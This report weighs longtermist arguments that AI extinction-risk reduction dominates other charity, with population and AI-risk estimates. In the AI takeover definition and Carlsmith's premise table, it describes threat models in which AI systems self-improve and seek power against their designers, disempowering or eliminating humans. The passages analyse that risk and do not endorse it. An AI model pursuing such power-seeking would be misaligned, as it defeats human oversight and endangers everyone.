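# Is reducing AI extinction risk morally dominant over every other altruistic use of resources?

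## What the claim says and how the argument runs

Some philosophers and philanthropists hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) does more good than any other use of charitable money or work. On the strongest version of this view, the margin is so wide that the good done by poverty relief, medicine and every other cause is negligible by comparison. The reasoning predates today's AI systems and began with reflections on nuclear war. It depends less on any particular technology than on how much value the future might hold and how much a small change in the odds of reaching that future is worth.

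A donor with one billion dollars could spend it on AI safety or on insecticide-treated bednets for regions with malaria. AI safety here means research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, together with policy work on how countries and companies develop them. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a life with nets costs around $4,000. If the good done grows in proportion to the spending, as they assume, the billion saves about 250,000 people. They have no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety, but offer what they regard as a cautious guess that the same sum would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe over the coming century by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. Since the nets are nearly certain to save many lives and the safety work will very probably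 avert no catastrophe, the case for preferring the safety work rests on how much a catastrophe would destroy.

### Three claims

Someone who tells the donor that AI risk "comes first" may mean any of three things, and they need different support.

*Marginal priority* is the claim that the next dollar or hour does the most good in one area. A donor who accepts it for AI safety will give a billion dollars there but may well give the next billion elsewhere, because sensible funders pick the best projects first and each further dollar does less good. The claim could be true even if a dollar spent on AI safety did only slightly more good than one spent on bed nets.

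*Dominance* is the much stronger claim that one use of altruistic resources is better than all others by so large a factor that a donor can set the others aside. *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, describes a common opinion that reducing risks to humanity's survival is astronomically more valuable than tackling poverty, inequality or global health. The paper criticizes the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best available ways of reducing such risks today have astronomical value.

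A *duty to act on dominance* would also mean that the donor ought to fund AI safety and would do wrong to buy the nets. This duty does not follow from facts about value alone, since many people think morality leaves room for promises, special relationships and personal projects even when something else would do more good.

The gap between marginal priority and dominance is partly a matter of arithmetic, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) show with a simplified model in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. In the model, money can go to present consumption or to reducing existential risk (defined below). Returns to both are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The world starts by spending 0.001% of its income on risk reduction, about $1 billion a year. If a dollar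 spent there initially does ten times as much good as a dollar given to people who live on about $500 a year, spending on risk can rise tenfold, to 0.01% of world income, before that advantage disappears. The best level is higher, at about 0.25%, because everyone shares consumption equally in the model's ideal allocation and nobody lives on $500 any more. If the initial advantage is instead 10,000 to one, the best level is about 71% of world income.

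Greaves and Tarsney concede that the case for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive. Still, the model shows that AI safety can be "the best buy at present" without settling how much should be spent on it. Both starting points give it priority at the margin, but one calls for a modest change in public and charitable budgets and the other for reorganising the world economy. Greaves and Tarsney think that there are reasonable grounds for either, and that the standard argument supports only "minimal longtermism", the view that a few kinds of decision-maker should direct significantly more resources to risks from technology. The donor's gift is already large enough for diminishing returns to matter, since in the model it would double a year's spending and its last dollar would do half as much good as its first.

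### The terms

The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives saved, the same as a project that is certain to save ten people.

*Extinction* means the death of all human beings with no human descendants. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of the value the future could have had. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might die out before it reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible. It might survive but never reach maturity. It might reach maturity in a dismally and irreparably flawed way, for instance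 by handing the world over to machines that lack consciousness, so that nobody remains to enjoy the wealth they produce. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. By "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the gradual change of our species into another need not count as a catastrophe.

*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not humans die out. In Greaves and MacAskill's scenario, an AI system at about human level improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities. Resources and safety from interference would help it with almost any goal, so it has an incentive to take over the world and to eliminate or permanently suppress human beings. A ruling AI might still keep people alive, and a war or an engineered pandemic that AI made possible could kill everyone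 without any AI taking control. Greaves and MacAskill treat AI mainly as a threat to the quality of a populous future. A ruling AI might settle the stars with a vast workforce of other AIs, whose lives could matter morally and could go well or badly. Much of the case for AI safety therefore concerns who controls and populates the future and how well they fare, rather than the prevention of extinction.

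The *total view* holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives makes it better. *Strong longtermism* holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. This view is not specific to AI. It could be true even if AI safety turned out to be hopeless, because money spent on preventing pandemics or asteroid impacts could still affect the far future.

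### From two wars to the far future

Parfit (1984) ended *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so a war that kills everyone would also eliminate the long future that survivors could have had after rebuilding.

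Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree with his judgement. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would point to the loss of the highest achievements, which would have come in future centuries. So the judgement does not depend on the total view alone, and Parfit rejected some of that view's implications in the same book. His comparison ranks outcomes but leaves out probability and cost. The donor also needs to know how much a billion dollars would change the probability of each outcome.

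In 2003, Nick Bostrom, whom Greaves and MacAskill name as a forerunner, offered a way to weigh those chances against other goods. His argument starts from an apparent case for haste. Stars are burning unused, losing energy that an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. Even on a conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion people to live. It therefore seems that a utilitarian should put speeding up technology above all else.

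Bostrom drew the opposite lesson because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could plausibly hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades. If the usable future lasts one billion years and its value is proportional to its length, a ten-year delay loses one millionth of one per cent of the total value, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years. The usable period runs to several billion years, so Bostrom could say that one point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, safety therefore matters more than speed almost regardless of the exact figures. Bostrom added that the balance is less clear for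 someone who cares only about people already alive, because those people may die while they wait.

Given its inputs, the arithmetic is hard to fault, but it depends heavily on the assumption that if civilisation survives the present danger, it will last roughly a billion years. The argument also compares safety only with speed, so its conclusion that safety matters more does not extend to everything else a donor might try.

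In 2013 Bostrom made the wider claim that anyone acting from impartial concern for humanity as a whole should treat reducing existential risk as a "dominant consideration". He estimated that if a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years, there would be at least 10^16 lives of normal length, even without space travel or conscious software. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom also proposed a rule called *Maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule has critics, and Bostrom himself offered it only as a rule of thumb because he thought there were clearly other moral ends.

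In the doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead defended a conclusion that is broader in one way and more guarded in others. Beckstead argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some actions we could take would shift the path of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and making it one millionth better in expectation would be enough. So what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the general course of the far future. Preventing extinction is one way to do this, since an x% risk of extinction lowers the future's expected value by x%. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might also improve the whole future by some fraction, and so might good political institutions that happen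 to last. Beckstead called such shifts trajectory changes and counted preventing a catastrophe as an extreme example. In this report, *trajectory change* covers only lasting improvements or losses in a future that avoids catastrophe.

Beckstead thought that reducing risk was potentially the most attractive option, partly because it does not require much knowledge of how people will live in the distant future. The thesis does not address what anyone is obliged to do. Beckstead did not claim to be very confident in it, but argued that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

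Greaves and MacAskill give the most careful statement of the claim. Their "axiological" strong longtermism is about what makes outcomes better or worse. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins, say, 100 years from now. The decisions they mean are those of a society or donor choosing between causes without restriction, and of a person choosing a career. They hold that the available long-run benefits are many times larger than the benefits of saving lives now, not that saving lives now is a small thing. A separate "deontic" version makes the corresponding claim about what we ought to do.

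Defenders of the claim also answer the objection that the effects of present actions fade over time. Most effects may fade, but some conditions of the world tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity will not evolve a second time. Rule by an AI system might be another, since software can copy itself indefinitely and does not age. If present spending can change which lasting condition the world enters, its effects will last as long as that condition does.

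In their comparison with nets, Greaves and MacAskill count only the lives that nets save in the near term and set aside the knock-on effects. A child who does not die of malaria will work, raise a family and affect others, and Beckstead points out that these effects could outweigh the immediate benefit. Greaves and MacAskill allow that nets might also turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, but they think this unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people this decade were also the best way to help people in a million years.

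The debate has since grown well beyond its founders. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) includes work by supporters and critics from philosophy, economics, psychology, law and other fields.

### The premises and the formula

Put together, the case for dominance and for a duty to act on it needs nine premises.

1. *The future may hold vastly many lives.* Without this, an AI catastrophe would still be among the worst events in history, but its cost would be on the scale of the present population.
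2. *AI could plausibly end that future.* Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and regard that as highly conservative.
3. *Resources can lower that chance.* A grave danger that money cannot touch gives the donor no reason to spend money on it.
4. *Survival now secures much of that future.* If some other disaster is likely to finish humanity off a century or two later, averting this one gains only the time in between. *High risk, low reward* directs its main objection here.
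5. *Catastrophe loses most of the value, and no other lever rivals it.* The premise weakens if AI successors would lead good lives of their own, or if a trajectory change could do as much good for the same money.
6. *Unborn lives count.* The total view says so. A person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only by being worse for people who exist or will exist anyway, generally does not treat the absence of future people as a loss.
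7. *Expected value should decide.* The donor must be willing to give up 250,000 nearly certain rescues for a chance of one in 100,000.
8. *Our estimates can guide action.* The probabilities are largely judgement, and it has to be reasonable to act on them.
9. *The best outcome is what we ought to pursue.* Someone could grant everything above and still deny that buying nets is wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill think their case is weakest at premises 3, 7 and 8, which concern the cost-effectiveness figures, the weight given to tiny probabilities, and our ignorance of long-run effects.

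For most of the list the consequences of doubt can be read off a single formula:

good done = absolute risk reduction × value lost in a catastrophe

The value of the donation follows from the definition of expected value. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the donor does nothing, and let *d* be the amount by which the billion lowers it. Write *S* for the expected value of the future if the catastrophe does not happen and *C* for its expected value if it does. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC* without the money and (1 − *p* + *d*)*S* + (*p* − *d*)*C* with it, so the donation adds *d*(*S* − *C*).

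The value lost is a difference, *S* − *C*, so the formula applies even if survival goes badly or the world after a catastrophe still has value. *S* already allows for later disasters, which is how premise 4 enters the calculation, and *C* includes any value in an AI-run future. The starting risk *p* drops out of the last line. With *S* and *C* fixed, a fall from 10% to 9% is therefore worth exactly as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, because both are reductions of one percentage point, even though the first cuts the risk by a tenth and the second by half. The starting risk does matter when an estimate is given in relative terms. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, suppose that a billion dollars would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and 1% of a 0.1% risk gives their 0.001 percentage points.

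Multiplied by 10^14 future lives, the smallest of their three estimates, that makes the billion spent on AI safety as good as saving one billion people, or 4,000 times as good as the nets. At that population, the nets do more good only if the money lowers the risk by less than one part in 400 million. But the lead is uncertain because it is a product of three uncertain numbers. If the number of future lives, the starting risk and the share of catastrophes averted are each ten times smaller, the lead shrinks from 4,000 times to four. AI safety would still be the better use of the donor's billion, but on a logarithmic curve like the one in Greaves and Tarsney, a fourfold lead disappears once spending on AI safety has quadrupled.

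## How many future lives are at stake

The value lost in an AI catastrophe depends above all on how many people would otherwise have lived. Estimates range from about 26 billion future births to 10^45 lives, a factor of more than 10^34. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about whether people will settle space, whether computers can host conscious minds, and whether future populations will grow to fill the available room.

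### From stars to lives

Bostrom's figure of more than ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay is based on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It contains about 10^13 stars, and Bostrom supposed that an average star could support about 10^10 biological people, roughly Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 people at once, or 10^23 lives per century if people live for about a hundred years. A century is about three billion seconds, which gives about 3 × 10^13 lives per second.

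The figure is much larger if software can have experiences. Bostrom used an estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10^42 operations per second. Typical estimates put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less, and simulating a convincing environment adds little to that. Dividing the two gives 10^25 simulated minds per star, or 10^38 lives per century across 10^13 stars. If a conscious mind needed a thousand times more computing power, the total would fall to 10^35.

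These figures are rates, so calculating a total also requires a duration. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates totals for several possible futures, six of which Greaves and MacAskill reproduce. Each total is the number of centuries civilisation lasts multiplied by its *carrying capacity*, the number of lives per century its resources could support. "Digital" means that conscious software is possible.

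| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Carrying capacity (lives per century) | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The duration used for Earth is one million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. The planet should stay habitable for much longer, a billion years, which is the duration Bostrom used to estimate 10^16 lives. The Milky Way scenarios last ten trillion years, until the era of stars ends.

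Settling other planets would not be enough to reach the larger totals. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the Milky Way has more than 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars. With ten billion people each, those planets would support about 2.5 × 10^18 lives per century, fewer than Newberry assigns to the Solar System alone. The Sun emits over two billion times the power that reaches Earth, and if a population of ten billion grew in proportion to the available sunlight, it would come close to Newberry's Solar System figure. The scenarios beyond Earth therefore seem to require vast artificial habitats.

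### Why the largest scenario sets the average

The expected number of future lives is a probability-weighted average, and the totals differ so much between scenarios that even a very unlikely one can dominate it. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone with only a 0.01% credence (degree of belief) that biological humanity will settle the Milky Way at carrying capacity. That scenario adds 0.0001 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives to the average. If the same person puts the other 99.99% on the Earth-only scenario, it adds about 10^14, which is negligible by comparison.

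Pessimism affects the average much less than a small chance of a very large future does. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. But if someone who expects ten billion lives per century for a million years allows a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, the average rises a hundredfold. Newberry estimates about 10^30 lives overall, or about 10^28 for someone extremely pessimistic about the more expansive scenarios.

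Greaves and MacAskill do not want their case to rest only on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they work with three lower figures:

- The *main estimate* is 10^24, which they regard as a minimum for any reasonable view. A 0.1% credence in the biological Solar System scenario would be enough to produce it, as would one chance in a trillion of filling the Milky Way.
- The *low estimate* is 10^18. It corresponds to one chance in a billion of the biological Solar System scenario, with no credence in digital minds or wider settlement.
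- The *restricted estimate* is 10^14, the Earth-only total, with no credence in any larger population.

Whether vast but improbable numbers should affect a decision is a separate question from how large the average is. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the credences should not be negligible by asking readers to compare how surprised they would be to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems with how surprised they would be to win the lottery. The comparison suggests that it would be rash to be nearly certain that nobody will leave the Solar System. It gives less support to the totals in the table, because people could settle many solar systems without ever filling them to capacity.

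### Capacity is not a forecast

Thorstad (2023) makes this objection in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Carrying capacity measures how many people a region could support, whereas demographers estimate how many children people will have. For most of history, population stayed close to carrying capacity because food limited growth and any surplus soon went to feeding more people. But industrial societies could support far more people than they do, and their birth rates have fallen as they have grown richer.

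Global fertility may already have fallen below the replacement rate. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations' central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion three decades later. Over the very long run, the number of future lives depends much less on the date and height of the peak than on what happens to the population afterwards.

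Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, followed the UN projection to 2100 and then assumed that every country would converge on a constant fertility rate. If that rate is 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, about 26 billion people are still to be born. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human lives would already have begun. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, found that the number of future births changes little with the exact rate, staying between 20 and 30 billion for any rate from 1.0 to 1.8.

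The total is finite because the sizes of successive generations form a shrinking geometric series. Replacement takes about 2.05 children per woman, so at 1.66 each generation is about 81% as large as the one before. All the generations together are therefore 1/(1 − 0.81), or a little over five, times the size of the first. At around 135 million births a year, a thirty-year generation has about four billion members, so the total is roughly 20 billion, which is close to the published result.

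Spears and colleagues use these projections to illustrate what sustained low fertility would do. They do not predict that it will last, but there is some evidence that it might. Geruso and Spears looked at 27 countries with reliable records where women's average number of children over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9, and it had not risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a statistical forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance that global fertility will remain below replacement out to 2300.

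A later recovery in fertility would make the total much larger. In the scenarios of Spears and colleagues, a return towards replacement that begins in 2125 stabilises the population at about 8 billion, and one that begins in 2175 stabilises it at between 2 and 4 billion. A population of 2 billion that lasts for a million years, with each person living for a hundred years, adds up to 2 × 10^13 lives, a fifth of the restricted estimate. The total falls to tens of billions only if fertility stays low until hardly anyone is left, and Geruso and Spears think there is little chance of that. They worry instead that a population of a few million or a few hundred million might be too small to survive a disaster that a larger one could withstand.

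Recovery might come from groups that keep having large families. If one million people averaged three surviving children per woman and all their descendants did the same, they would number ten billion after about 24 generations, or roughly seven centuries. Geruso and Spears doubt both assumptions, because fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too and many children leave the way of life they grew up in. They quote a finding that differences in fertility between families raise the overall rate by only about 4% per generation in low-fertility populations. In the online discussion *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*, a colleague of theirs adds that birth rates should be rising somewhere if selection for high fertility were already at work, and could not name a low-fertility country where they had risen over the past decade or two. These are good reasons not to expect a recovery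 by 2300, but weaker reasons to rule one out over the next million years, when selection would have far longer to act if people survive the decline.

Even if fertility recovered to replacement, the population would not grow to fill the galaxy. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) compares three standard economic models of fertility. Population reliably returns to a ceiling after a shock only in the Malthusian model, where resources limit its size. Economists mostly regard that model as irrelevant to modern societies. Alexandrie and Eden allow that its conditions might return, either through selection for higher fertility or because AI-driven growth eventually runs into limits on energy or land. Newberry's larger totals depend on something like this happening.

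Thorstad considers a future in which people expand into every available place, but more slowly than enthusiasts suppose. If settlers spend a thousand years building up each colony before moving five light-years to the next star, civilisation spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light, compared with 10% in an earlier model by Christian Tarsney. The settled sphere then grows twenty times more slowly and contains about 8,000 times fewer stars at any given date. This delay matters a great deal if a recurring risk is likely to end civilisation early, but little on Newberry's timescale of ten trillion years, since even the slower settlers could cross 100,000 light-years in 20 million years.

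A common reply to the demographic objection is that it is not certain, and even a small chance of a huge population keeps the expected number of future lives high. Ryan Greenblatt argues along these lines, in the discussion following Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, that very large populations are not vanishingly unlikely. Thorstad answers, in a podcast interview quoted there, that the case for reducing extinction risk can survive each such concession separately but perhaps not all of them together. In his illustrative numbers, someone who starts from 10^24 lives might give up eight zeros for demography and nine for recurring risk, leaving ten million. He is right that these reductions compound. But giving up eight zeros for demography means putting the chance of a very large population at one in a hundred million, and falling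 human birth rates do not justify that much confidence about every kind of future population.

### Digital minds

The possibility of digital minds is the main reason to doubt that human birth rates will determine how many future lives are at stake. Greenblatt points out that some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes this. Thorstad leaves such minds out of the demographic estimates but accepts that a digital population designed to value expansion might come much closer to its maximum size than a human one would. Digital minds would also find interstellar travel easier and could live in places that would kill a person.

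In Newberry's scenarios, including digital minds multiplies the total by 10,000 on Earth, by 1,000 in the Solar System and by a billion in the Milky Way. The multiplier applies only if the software is conscious or matters morally for some other reason. Greaves and MacAskill note that consciousness is not essentially biological according to leading theories in the philosophy of mind. On these theories, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a computer organised in the right way would be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue, or physical processes that ordinary computers lack, will reject the multiplier.

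However, doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious has to be extreme to change the average much. A 1% credence that they would be conscious lowers their contribution by a factor of 100, but the Milky Way total is still ten million times higher than it would be without them. Newberry counts in "human-life-equivalents", and there is no agreed way to decide how many of those to assign to a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours, or to a million identical copies of one mind. The digital totals are therefore uncertain in their units as well as their size. How good the lives of AI successors would be is a further question.

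### Other civilisations

All these totals treat space as empty unless people or their creations fill it. If other civilisations exist, they might occupy the same regions after our extinction, and an impartial observer would count their lives too. For the donor, the stakes are the difference in value between the future with us and the future without us. If others would fill 90% of the space anyway, with lives as good as ours, our extinction would reduce the total by only a tenth. Even if we survive, other civilisations could block our expansion, which would also lower the stakes.

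Both effects reduce the expected loss, but averaging over the possibilities again keeps it large. Nobody has detected another civilisation, so it would be hard to justify near-certainty that one will claim every star within our reach. A 1% chance that the Milky Way would otherwise stay empty preserves at least 1% of the expected loss. Others would have to replace all but one part in 10^22 of the Milky Way total of 10^36 to bring it down to the restricted estimate. The restricted estimate would change only if someone else came to live on Earth.

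### The count without speculation

A reader who gives no credence to digital minds or space settlement is left with the restricted estimate of 10^14, the figure behind AI safety's 4,000-fold lead over the nets. A stricter reader might also reject two of that estimate's assumptions. The first is that humanity will last a million years, a figure based on other mammals. Greaves and MacAskill also cite an estimate based on our own species' record, which puts humanity's expected future at 87,000 years or more when only natural dangers are considered. Ten billion lives per century for 87,000 years come to about 9 × 10^12, which reduces the lead over the nets to around 350. The second assumption is that population stays at or above its present level. If there is instead only a one-in-ten chance that fertility recovers, and population then settles at one billion, combining this with the shorter duration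 gives about 10^11 expected lives and a lead of roughly four.

If fertility never recovers, 26 billion births remain, and lowering the risk by one chance in 100,000 saves 260,000 future lives in expectation, compared with 250,000 people saved by the nets. The 26 billion figure is the lowest estimate, but relying on it requires certainty that birth rates will stay low until humanity dies out, which the demographers who calculated it do not claim. The restricted estimate of 10^14 therefore does not depend on people living in space or as software, but it does require expecting the population to recover and to last as long as a typical mammal species.

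## How likely it is that AI causes human extinction

Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bed nets requires only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century. Most published estimates are well above that, and a few are hundreds of times higher. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes over different periods, and nobody can check them the way meteorologists check rain forecasts.

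A probability of human extinction expresses how strongly someone expects it. We can check forecasts of a 70% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast, but we can't check extinction estimates this way, because extinction has never happened and could happen only once. Suppose one person puts the risk this century at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives. Survival would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate, because the first person gave it a probability of 99% and the second gave it 90%. Judging the estimates therefore means looking at how people arrived at them and how well the same people forecast nearer events.

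### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in the autumn of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Some of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", each answering one of three versions of the question.

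| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The median describes a typical respondent, but a donor who calculates expected value and trusts all the respondents equally should use the mean, which is about three times the median for the first question.

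The wording also affected the answers. Respondents asked about AI destroying or disempowering humanity through loss of control gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about AI advances doing so in any way, although the narrower event cannot be more probable. This may be because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a larger effect in another study, where college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. The graduates gave much lower numbers when they saw example odds for other rare events. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are AI experts with no known skill at forecasting.

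No later survey on this scale appears to have replaced it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses it as the human benchmark for 241 language models from 33 developers, which answered the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence, since the models were trained on much of the same human writing, which probably includes discussion of these surveys.

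Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the discussion began, but these people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and in the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This could be because studying the arguments reveals a real danger, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

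### Forecasters and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants exchanged arguments and then gave estimates. The organisers could not score the long-run answers until 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

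The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Few participants changed their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned and sceptical groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the risk this century and ended almost as far apart, but their views were closer on the risk over the next 1,000 years, so part of the dispute is about timing.

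*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer project that regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put this chance at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant. The median was 10% if AI instead matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

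These are not probabilities of extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. "Catastrophe" can mean something even milder. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

In the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts. It is harder to judge whether such harms would grow to threaten everyone. Some panellists expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before that could happen.

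One recent forecast suggests that the panel underrates the pace of progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. One such miss proves little, but the panel's answers imply that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely.

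### Estimates from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

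Others have given similar or higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give a figure of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction.

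People inside AI labs know the newest systems better than outsiders do. But many safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried, so their views, like those of the Harvard audience, are not a random sample. Some readers saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, although Axios notes that influential figures in AI have voiced such estimates for years. Axios also says that people in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so the figure may not come from a calculation.

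### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, so readers can at least see where the overall estimate comes from. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion.

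| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power against their designers' intentions, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
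| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise is given 40% because there are considerations on both sides. Developers train systems by rewarding good performance and do not directly control the goals that result, but testing should expose many dangerous goals before release. The fifth is given 40% because society might recover from a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the loss of all human power, and it might provoke a worldwide ban.

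Small changes to the inputs have a large combined effect. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points more than doubles the result, to 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises also tends to push an estimate down. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, and someone who never goes above 80% for a single premise can reach at most about 26% after six premises, or 7% after twelve, even if both lists describe the same event. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then warnings have failed and control has proved difficult, so the next step is more likely than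 it looks from today. Finally, a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident, so Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound.
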